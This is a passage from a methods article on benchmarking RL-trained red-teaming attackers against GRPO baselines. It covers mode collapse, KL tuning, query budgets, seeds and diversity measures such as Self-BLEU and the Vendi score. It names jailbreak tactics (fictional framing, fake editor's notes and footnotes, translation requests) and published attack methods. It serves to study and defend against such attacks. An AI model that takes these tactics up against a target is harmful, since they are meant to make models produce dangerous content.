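The exponential formula gives the optimal solution to a simple objective, but GRPO optimises a slightly different one. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) studies the attacker that GRPO would produce if trained to convergence. This attacker differs from the formula because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and because its penalty estimates the usual KL divergence but has a different gradient.

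Under their analysis, with very large groups, the final probability of an attack is

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y) / β),

where A(y) is the attack's average advantage. In the example above, an attacker that almost always uses the stronger attack has a mean reward of about 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The weaker attack then has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.9) / 0.3 = −1. At β = 0.1, it keeps about 5% of the probability, much as in the ideal. At β = 0.005, it keeps 0.5 / 201, or about 0.25%. That is far more than one in 10^26, but it still means only one attack in 400.

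Real training departs from this calculation as well:

- Groups are small, so an attack that never turns up in a sample of 16 can't earn a reward.
- Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which slows each update.
- Their analysis treats an attack as a single choice, whereas the model builds it token by token with weights that all its attacks share. Reinforcing one editor's note probably makes other editor's notes likelier too.
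- Training usually stops before the attacker has settled. If the target is learning at the same time, there may be no fixed point to settle at.

The formulas therefore indicate the direction of the pressure and its sensitivity to β, but they can't predict how varied a particular baseline will be after 24 updates.

### Three runs that narrowed

Tava's first preprint tested whether narrowing would appear with a pure success reward and the safeguards described above. The goals came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. Tava set aside 286 for training, 26 for development and 208 for a final test, and each run trained on 96 of the 286.

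Training ran for 12 rounds, each with two updates to the attacker and one to the target. The target learned from pairs of replies in which a short refusal was marked as better than the harmful answer an attack had produced. It also trained on harmless requests so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the 26 development goals. Tava tested these on the original target, because success against a target that was also changing would reflect both the attacker's progress and the target's. Tava then divided the average embedding distance between attacks for the same goal by the corresponding average for the untrained attacker. A result of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

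At the final check, the three runs had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their starting diversity, while attack success had risen steeply. Two runs first became more diverse, one reaching 1.41 times its starting level after one update and the other 1.66 times after two. No run fell below 0.75 before the tenth update. One run recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a single checkpoint could easily have been misleading.

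The tactics also changed. Across the three runs, requests for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, made up 53% of the successful attacks in the first three updates and 16% in the last three. Fictional and hypothetical framing rose from 14% to 63%.

The three runs gave similar results, so the narrowing is probably not due to chance, at least on these goals. But all three used the same 26 development goals, attacker and target models, and judge. Tava never scored the 208 test goals, and no person checked the judge's verdicts or the tactic labels. The experiment also had no comparison condition, so it could not show what caused the narrowing.

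### Looking for the cause

The second preprint compared three conditions, with one run of each. The *co-trained* condition repeated the earlier set-up, the *frozen-target* condition kept the target fixed, and the *half-rate* condition halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava planned to analyse the results after 12 attacker updates, but decided to continue to 24 after seeing them, so the later figures are exploratory.

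| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial spread kept after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Initial spread kept after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a target that never learned, which suggests that the narrowing isn't caused by the target learning to block other attacks. The half-rate attacker kept more variety, but it had also learned much less after 12 updates. When Tava compared the attackers at points where 40% to 60% of their attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker was less varied than the co-trained one.

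The differences in timing are uncertain. The co-trained and frozen-target runs had the same settings and random seed until the target's first update, which came after two attacker updates, yet their spread already differed by 0.16 by then. The attacker in the frozen-target run had also made two very large jumps away from its starting model, which may have made it narrow earlier. Large jumps can't fully explain the narrowing, however, because the half-rate attacker made none in its first 19 updates and still lost 29% of its spread by the end.

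Tava's records suggest that the success reward was the main cause of the attacks' narrow range. Successful attacks on a goal were more alike than the full pool of attacks on it. In the three new runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times the average distance in the pool, and it was also smaller at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. Those updates are not independent tests, because each attacker was trained from the previous one. But the gap was present from the first update, so the reward favoured a narrower set of attacks than the attacker was producing.

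New attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar one from the previous round on the same goal. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just learned, which again suggests that narrowing does not require a changing target.

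In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of training attacks over updates 7 to 11, but in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. Attacks with other openings were still succeeding 52% of the time, against 62% for the common one. The KL derivation shows how such a modest gap can have a large effect. At β = 0.005, a difference of ten percentage points would make the favoured kind of attack hundreds of millions of times likelier under the ideal policy.

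The causal explanation is still incomplete, because Tava did not measure whether an update raised the probability of the particular attacks it rewarded and did not try a different reward. In the three earlier runs, a tactic's overrepresentation among successes barely predicted its growth in the next round, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations in the three new runs were higher, at 0.30 to 0.65. It is also unclear why some attacks did better. They may have exploited a weakness in the target or suited the judge.

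The cap of 512 attacks per update probably did not cause the narrowing, because the chosen attacks closely resembled the full set. Groups with only one successful attack do not explain all of it either. Their share of the positive advantage had fallen below 8% by the end of the earlier runs, yet the attacks kept narrowing. Longer attacks accounted for only part of the measured decline in diversity.

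### Why more random wording did not help

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to fix the problem directly in the study that prompted Tava's work. They noticed that their attacker's *entropy* fell during training, meaning its choice of each next word became more predictable. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps, one with no remedy and two with different methods for keeping entropy up. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per goal against GPT-4.1.

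Without either remedy, 83.9% of attacks succeeded, and the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.30. An entropy bonus raised the distance to 0.34 but cut the success rate to 73.4%. The other remedy, which rebalances the training signal between words that raise entropy and words that lower it, barely changed either figure.

The researchers also read the attacks and found that the attacker without a remedy nearly always presented a request as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, the attacker also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still relied on a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker write incoherent text.

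This is evidence against treating an entropy bonus as an easy way to add variety to the baseline. The evidence is fairly thin, because each condition had only one attacker and no independent readers counted the tactics. The same attackers had a KL weight of 0.1, twenty times Tava's, so a heavier penalty does not guarantee a varied baseline. The projects differ in too many other ways to say how much the heavier penalty helped.

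### Ways to make the baseline needlessly weak

A researcher can handicap the baseline without meaning to. These are the main ways:

- *An untuned KL weight.* Copying a default is no protection. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default of 0.04 in a popular training library, and suggest that the reward may largely override the starting model at that value.
- *No goals in the prompt.* Every attack then starts from the same text, and the attacker can repeat whatever works on any topic. The moderation-only baseline of Beutel and colleagues, which scored 0% on specific goals, shows how badly such an attacker can do when the test has goals that its training ignored.
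- *Overtraining.* The attacker goes on narrowing after further training has stopped finding new weaknesses.
- *A single seed.* One run may happen to settle on an unusually narrow set of tactics, or fail to learn at all.
- *Greedy decoding.* If the attacker always picks its most probable next word during the test, it writes one attack per goal, however many tries it has. Its variety on each goal is zero by construction.

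A baseline can also look weak because of a poor implementation rather than the algorithm itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an earlier team found GRPO unstable for training an attacker and a target together. In their own work, GRPO was stable after they first trained the attacker alone and scaled each part of the reward separately.

Adding the goals to the prompt and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 take almost no work. The other repairs take more, but still much less than developing a new method.

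### Repairs that a fair test includes

A *KL sweep* means training the baseline at several KL weights and reporting all the results. In the Gopher study, across three weights from 0.3 to 0.4, the success rate fell from 42% to 14% and the attacks became much more varied. A paper that used only 0.3 would have compared its method with a very repetitive attacker.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows how testing a baseline at several settings can change whether a new method looks better. The paper proposes replay, which trains a model again on correct solutions it found earlier, and compares it with ordinary KL penalties at six weights from 0.001 to 0.3. None of the tasks involves red teaming. On the PantryPlan task, a weight of 0.3 beat replay on variety, 0.93 to 0.56, and slightly beat it on the chance of solving a problem within eight tries, 83% to 80%. On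 MathIR, a mathematical task, the same weight cut that chance to 21%, while replay reached 82%. The best KL weight for one task can make the baseline perform badly on another, so the weight needs tuning on the goals and target being tested.

The exponential formula can help to choose the range of β to sweep. Suppose a developer wants to keep attacks that succeed up to 30 percentage points less often than the best one, at no less than a tenth of its frequency. If training followed the formula exactly, β would have to be at least 0.3 / log(10), or 0.13. GRPO won't match that figure exactly, but a sweep that went no higher than 0.01 would clearly be too low. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from the sweep: maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts it.

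*Earlier checkpoints* need no extra training, because the run has already passed through them. In Tava's second study, after eight updates, the co-trained attacker succeeded within eight tries on 92% of development goals, and its attacks were slightly more varied than the untrained attacker's. Sixteen updates later, it succeeded on every goal but had lost 45% of its initial spread. The early attacker may well be better for a developer looking for different weaknesses, but not for one who cares about single-try success, which kept rising for longer.

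More training can make both scores worse. Between the last two checks in the first study, one run's first-attempt success fell from 92% to 85%, and its remaining spread fell from 0.67 to 0.63. With 26 goals, that drop in success is only two goals, so it could be noise. But a researcher who kept only the last checkpoint would have lost some variety with no visible gain in success. Researchers should choose the checkpoint using development goals and run the final comparison on a separate set. Otherwise, they may pick a checkpoint that did well on the test goals by chance, which would inflate the baseline's score.

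*Pooled seeds* means training the baseline several times and drawing an equal share of its attacks from each run. At the end of Tava's first study, fictional or hypothetical framing made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successful attacks in the three runs. A pool with equal numbers of successes from each would contain 58%, which is much better than the narrowest run but much worse than the most varied one. Pooling protects against an unlucky seed, but it can't restore a tactic that has disappeared from every run. The researcher should also report the runs separately, since a pooled figure doesn't show how much they differ.

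*Removing duplicates* is the easiest repair. The attacker writes more attacks than the test needs, and a program discards any that are nearly identical to one already kept. This can happen before the target sees them, so it doesn't use up any of the attacker's tries. The filter would have removed many attacks by the end of Tava's first study. Tava's cutoff for a near-duplicate was a cosine similarity of 0.95, which still lets through paraphrases of a single template, so a fair test might also try a lower cutoff. If the filtered baseline finds as many kinds of failure as the diversity-seeking method, a developer could get the same benefit by adding a few lines of code to the baseline.

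## Equalising budgets, inputs and tuning

Even a carefully trained baseline can lose unfairly if the other method gets more tries, better starting material or more tuning. Both methods should have the same amount of everything in the table below. Where that is impossible, researchers should report how much each one had. The right-hand column is only a rule of thumb, because the advantage depends on the methods being compared.

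| Item | What to equalise or report | Who usually gains if researchers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries in training | Every message to the target while the attacker learns | A trained attacker over an untrained one; otherwise, the one that samples more per update |
| Target queries in testing | Every message to the target, including drafts | Attackers that refine an attack before submitting it |
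| Attacker compute | Text read and written, and training time | Diversity-seeking methods that write and compare many candidates |
| Judge calls | Every verdict, including those used to choose among drafts | Search methods, many of which seek diversity |
| Attempts per goal | The same k, with results at several values of k | The baseline at k = 1; the diversity-seeking method at large k |
| Seed prompts | The same starting attacks for both, or none | The method that starts from attacks known to work, often an archive search |
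| Goal lists | The same training goals and the same unseen test goals | On diversity, an attacker with set goals; on success, one that picks its own |
| Attacker size | The same starting model | The new method, if the baseline comes from an older paper |
| Hyperparameter trials | The same number of settings, and of runs per setting | The new method, because its inventors want it to work |
| Checkpoint rule | One rule for both, fixed beforehand | The new method, if only it gets to use its best checkpoint |

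The few-shot results in the Gopher study showed that a larger attacker isn't always better, so a size mismatch makes a comparison hard to interpret even when the baseline had the bigger model.

### Why equal training steps are not equal cost

Giving both attackers the same number of training steps may not equalise their budgets, because a step can involve very different amounts of work. Tava's attacker wrote 1,536 attacks per update, or 36,864 over 24 updates. *PRIOR* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sampled 2,560 answers per update (five for each of 512 questions), or 81,920 over 32 updates. *PRIOR* therefore used a third more updates than Tava but more than twice as many samples.

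A single attack can also require more than one query. A five-message attack needs five replies from the target. GPT-Red can send drafts to the target and revise them before it submits a final attack, and OpenAI bases the reward on the final attack alone. Counting only submitted attacks would leave out the queries used for drafts.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two programs learning to reach a goal. One explores for 9,999 moves on its first attempt, while the other gets there in 100. On the second attempt, the explorer may look like a much faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Patterson and colleagues therefore use a fixed number of moves instead of a fixed number of attempts. The equivalent in red teaming is a fixed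 number of target queries.

Training queries matter most when one of the attackers is untrained. Suppose both get 50 tries at each of 200 test goals, but the trained one has already used Tava's 36,864 queries in training. The untrained attacker could use that many queries for another 184 tries per goal. If each of its tries has an independent 1% chance of success, it succeeds on about 39% of the goals in 50 tries and 90% in 234.

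This calculation counts too many queries against the trained attacker if a developer will use it again. A developer who tests ten models with one attacker can reasonably assign a tenth of the training queries to each. The simplest solution is to report training and test queries separately and state how many uses the training queries are divided across.

### Plotting results against target queries

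A plot is more informative than one success rate at the end, because the better attacker may change with the budget. To make one:

1. Put cumulative target queries on the horizontal axis.
2. Put the quantity that the claim needs on the vertical axis, such as the share of goals reached or the number of distinct successes.
3. Draw one version with test queries only. Draw a second in which each trained attacker's curve begins after its training and tuning queries.
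4. Show each training run as a thin line and the mean as a thick one.

If two curves cross, the crossing point is the budget at which the other attacker becomes the better choice.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind with a single attacker, an internal model not trained further for the experiment. The model either wrote N independent attacks or sent N attacks in sequence, where it could study each result before writing the next. Its task was to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction, such as one from an app's developer. A test case counted as a success if at least one attack worked. More queries helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded in more test cases with the same number of queries, and its advantage was clearest at large budgets.

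Both conditions used the same attacker model, so the difference must come from how it used its queries. Equal queries didn't mean equal information, however, because the tool for testing drafts can return the target's full reply, the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and feedback from judge models. Processing this output probably also takes more computing power. An independent attacker that learns nothing from its failures is also a fairly weak comparison, so the result doesn't show how a trained baseline would compare.

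The same paper reports that GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of target calls, and that it tended to make more calls. Part of its lead in overall success rate could therefore come from the extra calls.

Another of OpenAI's plots shows the progress of GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 against the number of attacker tokens used. Each model worked through ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, and could carry lessons from one task to the next. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The comparison is useful to someone who already has both models, but it doesn't show whether GPT-Red was worth training, because it leaves out the enormous training cost.

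### Calls and tokens can rank methods differently

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a common framework for 37 published attack methods and measured what many of them cost against GPT-5.2. The table below combines some of these costs with the methods' success rates on the same model.

| Method | General approach | Total tokens | Calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Repeatedly mutates prompts | 9.44 million | 9,705 | 11% |
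| DrAttack | Breaks up a request and reassembles it | 6.75 million | 3,224 | 32% |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation over several turns | 6.11 million | 1,161 | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 5.14 million | 9,406 | 2% |
| X-Teaming | Uses several cooperating models | 1.6 to 3.3 million | Not given | 75.5% |
| ICA | Puts examples in front of the request | Under 0.2 million | Not given | 14% |

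AutoDAN made eight times as many calls as Crescendo but used fewer tokens. A researcher could make either method look more efficient by choosing whether to report calls or tokens. The table also shows that a larger budget doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, since ICA succeeded slightly more often than GPTFuzzer with less than a fortieth of the tokens.

Wang and colleagues kept some of the inputs equal. Every method that needed a helper model used DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-4o-mini judged all the results. But each method had its own number of iterations and its own query limit, so the success rates don't show which method is best at a given budget. The totals also don't separate calls to the target from calls to helper models. A fair comparison would need each method's success at several budgets, with the two kinds of call counted separately.

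### What a sorted list of known attacks achieves

Some of a new attacker's success may come from its starting material. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much an attacker can achieve with a simple record of past results. Every method used the same fixed library of 30 published attacks and had five attempts at each harmful request. None could write new attacks, so they could only choose which attacks to try first.

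The simplest scheduler tried the attacks in a fixed order, sorted by their success rates on 50 earlier requests. A second had GPT-4o rank the attacks for each request, using the past rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. A third used *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack, draws one value from each range, and tries the attacks with the highest draws first. It then updates the ranges from the results. The last combined GPT-4o's ranking with a running record of successes and failures.

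| How the scheduler ordered the attacks | GPT-5.2, first attempt | GPT-5.2, within five | With LlamaGuard, within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 19% | Not reported |
| By past success rate | 36% | 77% | 19% |
| By a language model's ranking | 39% | 79% | 28% |
| By Thompson sampling | 43.2% | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| By ranking and running record | 44% | 79.8% | 34.6% |

With five attempts, sorting attacks by past success gained 58 percentage points over a random order. The best of the more elaborate schedulers gained less than three more. The language model's ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request, while the attacks in the sorted order used about 3,500. Roughly 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache, which usually lowers the price, but the comparison should still include this cost.

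The sorted order was much less useful when conditions changed. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content, pushed the attack with the best past record out of the top ten. The combined scheduler then succeeded on 34.6% of requests, compared with 19% for sorting. Sorting also relies on earlier testing. Testing 30 attacks on 50 requests takes at least 1,500 attempts, which the cost per request leaves out.

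The study didn't include a trained attacker, so it can't show whether a sorted library would beat one. But it does show why seed prompts should count towards the budget. If a diversity-seeking method starts from a library of working attacks and the baseline starts from a bare instruction, the library may account for much of the difference in results. The baseline should get the same library. The sorted library on its own should also be a baseline, as should repeated sampling of the unmodified request.

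### Why one training run is not enough

Training the same attacker twice produces different results, because the attacks it happens to sample early affect what it learns next. Researchers usually get a new run by changing the *seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices.

A confidence interval calculated over test goals doesn't include this variation. It estimates how one particular trained attacker would do on other goals like these, whereas a claim about a method concerns the attackers that the method would produce if someone trained it again. For a single run tested on G goals, the uncertainty about the method is roughly

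standard error² = (variation between runs)² + (variation between goals)² / G.

Testing on more goals reduces the uncertainty from sampling goals, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose an attacker from one training run succeeds on 60% of 200 goals, and success rates across repeated runs would have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval is about ±7 points if it accounts only for the sampling of goals, and about ±12 if it also accounts for variation between runs. With 2,000 goals, these fall to about ±2 and ±10. A large test set can therefore make a single lucky run look like convincing evidence for the method.

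In an example from outside red teaming, *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured the same behavioural effect in every run. The first reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the second gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each effect was statistically significant when its run was tested on its own. A researcher who had used only the second seed would have concluded that the second reward had a much larger effect, while one who had used only the third would have concluded that the first reward had the larger effect.

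*What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single-seed run as evidence for a measurement whose error can be bounded from within the run, but not for a claim that training produced a gain or that a method is stable. In red teaming, a single trained attacker can prove that the target has a particular weakness, but not that one training method finds more weaknesses than another.

### How many runs to do

Three runs are common and better than one, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how much runs vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model three times and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7). Even so, the differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested.

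The usual interval for a mean is

mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √(number of runs).

For a 95% interval, t is close to 1.96 when there are many runs, but Patterson and colleagues point out that it rises to 4.303 with three. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, three runs give an interval of about ±11 points. Ten runs reduce t to 2.262 and the interval to about ±3. With ten runs of each attacker, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±4, so a five-point advantage would be just large enough to detect.

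That formula assumes that results have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The *bootstrap* avoids this assumption by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed runs and measuring how much the answer changes, but it works poorly with few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained game-playing programs at least 100 times each, then checked how well small samples would have represented the whole set. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with ten, but these intervals pooled results from 26 games, and a study of one target model has less to pool.

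Ten runs can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues studied a learning algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. The chance that ten runs contain no such failure is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For that algorithm, they needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

Ten runs per attacker is a reasonable number for a main claim when the budget allows. Three may be enough if the difference is very large and every run favours the same method. If ten runs with a large attacker exceed the budget, ten with a smaller one will often give better evidence about the training method than a single run with the large one, although the result may not hold for the larger model.

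Each run should repeat the whole method. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of its last training stage while keeping the earlier stages fixed, and notes that the resulting spread doesn't measure variation in the full pipeline. The same limit applies to a diversity-seeking method that first generates a list of goals and then trains an attacker on them. If all ten runs share one list, their spread doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different list.

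### How to report individual runs

The clearest report has one row per run, alongside the mean and its interval. Each row should include both success and diversity, because a method whose runs are each either effective or varied is quite different from one whose runs are both, even if the averages match.

A mean can also be far from the result of any single run. If half the runs find 5 tactics and the other half find 15, the mean is 10. A confidence interval won't show this split, because it describes uncertainty about the mean and narrows with more runs. A developer who plans to train only one attacker may find a *tolerance interval* more useful. It estimates the range that contains a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, and its width doesn't shrink to zero as runs are added.

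Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging, so a few extreme results affect the score less. But Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide real failures. If two of ten attackers never learn to attack, those runs should stay in the report because a developer needs to know about them.

Results can vary with the order of requests as well as with training. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested Thompson sampling on five orders of the same requests because the method learned from one request to the next. Under SmoothLLM, a defence that tests altered copies of each prompt, success within five attempts varied by 8 points across the orders, while Thompson sampling's average gain over simple sorting was only 3.8 points. The paper plots each order separately, along with the mean and range, so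 readers can see how far one unlucky order could have changed the result.

### Equal tuning and one checkpoint rule

Trying more settings raises an attacker's best score even if no setting is better than the others. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best of ten single runs will beat the true average by about 6.8 points. If the baseline gets only two trials, its best run will be about 2.5 points above average, so the method with ten trials appears 4.3 points better through luck alone.

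Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage process that helps to prevent this. In the first stage, researchers try each setting with several runs, and extend the range if the best setting lies at its edge. In the second, they run the actual comparison with the chosen settings and new seeds, so that lucky tuning runs don't count towards the result. A wider search still has a real benefit, so both attackers need the same number of tuning trials, including the KL weights tried for the baseline.

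Checkpoint rules can cause a similar bias. Agarwal and colleagues found game-playing papers that compared new methods' highest scores during training with older methods' final scores. Scoring one older method both ways changed its result by more than the reported gap between methods. The researchers found strong evidence that this older method was better than CURL, a newer method that had appeared to beat it.

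The baseline and the new method need the same definition of the best checkpoint, such as the one with the most distinct successes on development goals within a fixed number of queries. Attack success and diversity can peak at different checkpoints, so if researchers choose the baseline's checkpoint by success and the new method's by a mixture of success and diversity, part of the difference in results will come from the selection rule.

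### A worked budget sheet

The sheet below is for an imaginary comparison on the web-page assistant, with invented numbers. The diversity-seeking attacker gets a novelty reward, which requires a numerical representation of every training attack.

| Item | Success-maximising baseline | Novelty-reward attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | One 14-billion-parameter model | The same model |
| Seed prompts | None | None |
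| Goals | 300 training, 40 development, 200 test | The same lists |
| One training run | 60 updates × 50 goals × 10 attacks = 30,000 queries | 30 updates × 50 goals × 20 attacks = 30,000 queries |
| Tuning | 6 settings × 2 runs = 360,000 queries | 6 settings × 2 runs = 360,000 queries |
| Final training | 10 new runs = 300,000 queries | 10 new runs = 300,000 queries |
| Checkpoint selection | 22 runs × 5 checkpoints × 40 goals × 10 tries = 44,000 queries | The same, 44,000 queries |
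| Final test | 10 runs × 200 goals × 50 tries = 100,000 queries | The same, 100,000 queries |
| **Total target queries** | **804,000** | **804,000** |
| Judge calls | 804,000 | 804,000 |
| Attacks represented numerically for the reward | 0 | 660,000 |
| Text written by the attacker | 150 tokens per attack, 121 million in all | 250 tokens per attack, 201 million in all |

The novelty-reward attacker makes half as many updates because it samples twice as many attacks for each goal. Matching the attackers at 60 updates would have given it 30,000 extra queries per run. If its developers think 30 updates are too few, they can try sampling fewer attacks per goal as one of their six tuning settings.

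The sheet still leaves the baseline with about 80 million fewer tokens of attack text than the novelty-reward attacker. A researcher could let the baseline use those tokens to write extra candidates in the final test. At 150 tokens per candidate, it could write about six for every attack it sends, and a filter could discard near-duplicates before they reach the target. If the novelty-reward attacker still finds more kinds of failure, the amount of text it wrote is unlikely to be the reason.

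## Measuring how varied the attacks are

Even with equal budgets, which attacker ranks as more diverse can depend on the diversity measure. Suppose attackers A and B each produce 100 successful attacks on the web-page assistant. A writes 50 editor's notes and 50 fake footnotes. B writes 90 editor's notes and one attack of each of ten other kinds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that attacks of the same kind are identical, and that attacks of different kinds are unrelated and share no words.

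| Measure | A | B | More varied attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 1.00 | 0.90 | B |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.51 | 0.19 | A |
| Entropy over kinds | 0.69 | 0.56 | A |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 1.7 | A |
| Distinct kinds | 2 | 11 | B |

These results are all correct. A spreads its attacks more evenly across the kinds it found, while B found nine more kinds. A developer who wants to know how many weaknesses the assistant has would prefer B's set, even though three of the five measures rank A higher.

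### Self-BLEU

BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It measures how much of a text's wording also appears in one or more reference texts. For sequences of up to four words, it is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the text's words that appear in the references, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The factor b lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its references. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed using BLEU within a single set of generated texts, comparing each text with all the rest:

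Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(text i, the other n − 1 texts).

All of A's attacks have exact copies in the set, so each scores 1. Ninety of B's attacks do too, but the other ten score 0, which brings the average down to 0.90. Self-BLEU mainly measures whether a text has a close copy in the set, and is barely affected by how many copies there are. An attacker that wrote 50 different attacks twice each would score 1, the same as A, which has two kinds of attack.

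Published Self-BLEU values are hard to compare. In results from Zhu and colleagues, the same model scored 0.95 with sequences of up to two words and 0.49 with sequences of up to five. Two of their six models swapped ranks when the limit was three words. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation, and versions that varied greatly between papers. It adds that the original code may mistakenly count each text among its own references, which would give both attackers in the example a score of 1.

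### Mean pairwise embedding distance

An *encoder* is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The mean pairwise distance is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where eᵢ is the embedding of attack i and the sum covers every pair once. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give the general recipe. Any score for the similarity of two sentences becomes a diversity measure if researchers average it over all pairs and reverse its sign.

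A's 100 attacks make 4,950 pairs. Of these, 2,500 combine a note with a footnote, so D is 0.51. Only 945 of B's pairs combine different kinds, which gives a D of 0.19.

Rare kinds have little effect on this average. If B replaced its ten rare attacks with ten copies of one fake footnote, it would lose nine of its eleven kinds, but D would fall only from 0.19 to 0.18. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that the measure also flattens out at high values. Ten equally common, unrelated kinds give a D of about 0.90, and twenty give about 0.95.

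Tava's figures for the spread that attackers kept are ratios of this distance. If d_b(u) is the average distance between attacks on goal b after u updates, then

retained spread = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

with both sums over the same goals. A goal on which the untrained attacker was already varied has more influence on this ratio than one on which it was repetitive.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to give an effective number of distinct items. The calculation has four steps:

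1. Put the similarity of every pair of attacks into an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions of variation.
4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

When the kinds of attack are unrelated, each kind contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the attacks. A's eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, so its score is exp(0.69), or 2.0. B has one eigenvalue of 0.9 and ten of 0.01, so its score is exp(0.56), or 1.7. B's set therefore counts as less varied than A's, even though it has eleven kinds of attack and A's has two.

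Unlike average distance, the Vendi score doesn't level off as the number of kinds of attack grows, so twenty equally common, unrelated kinds score 20. It can also show whether an attacker ties each tactic to one goal. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with coloured shapes, but the idea also applies to goals and tactics. Suppose two attacks have a similarity of 1 if they share both goal and tactic, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One attacker writes two attacks on each of two goals, always using one tactic for the first goal and another for the second. Another attacker also writes four attacks, but tries both tactics on both goals. The average distance is 0.67 for each attacker, but the Vendi scores are 2.0 and 2.8.

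The Vendi score counts the kinds of attack only if the encoder gives unrelated attacks a similarity near 0, which real encoders may not do. In Tava's second study, the untrained attacker's attacks on different goals were only 0.23 apart on average. In the first of the three earlier runs, the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.221 to 0.143. If all eight attacks on a goal were equally far apart, their Vendi score would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.9, and the starting score would have been 2.4 even if each attack had used a different tactic. With real embeddings, the Vendi score is therefore better for comparing attackers than for counting kinds of attack.

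*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores with different sensitivities to rare items. The score of order q is

(Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

and the ordinary Vendi score is the limit as q approaches 1. A scores 2.0 at every order above 0, because its two kinds are equally common. B's score depends heavily on the order:

| Order | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
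| B's score | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

B beats A at any order below about 0.87. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. Researchers need to fix the order beforehand, because choosing it after seeing these results would let them decide whether A or B wins.

### Entropy and counts over categories

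Researchers can also label each attack with a category and measure how the attacks divide among the categories. If p_k is the share of attacks in category k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

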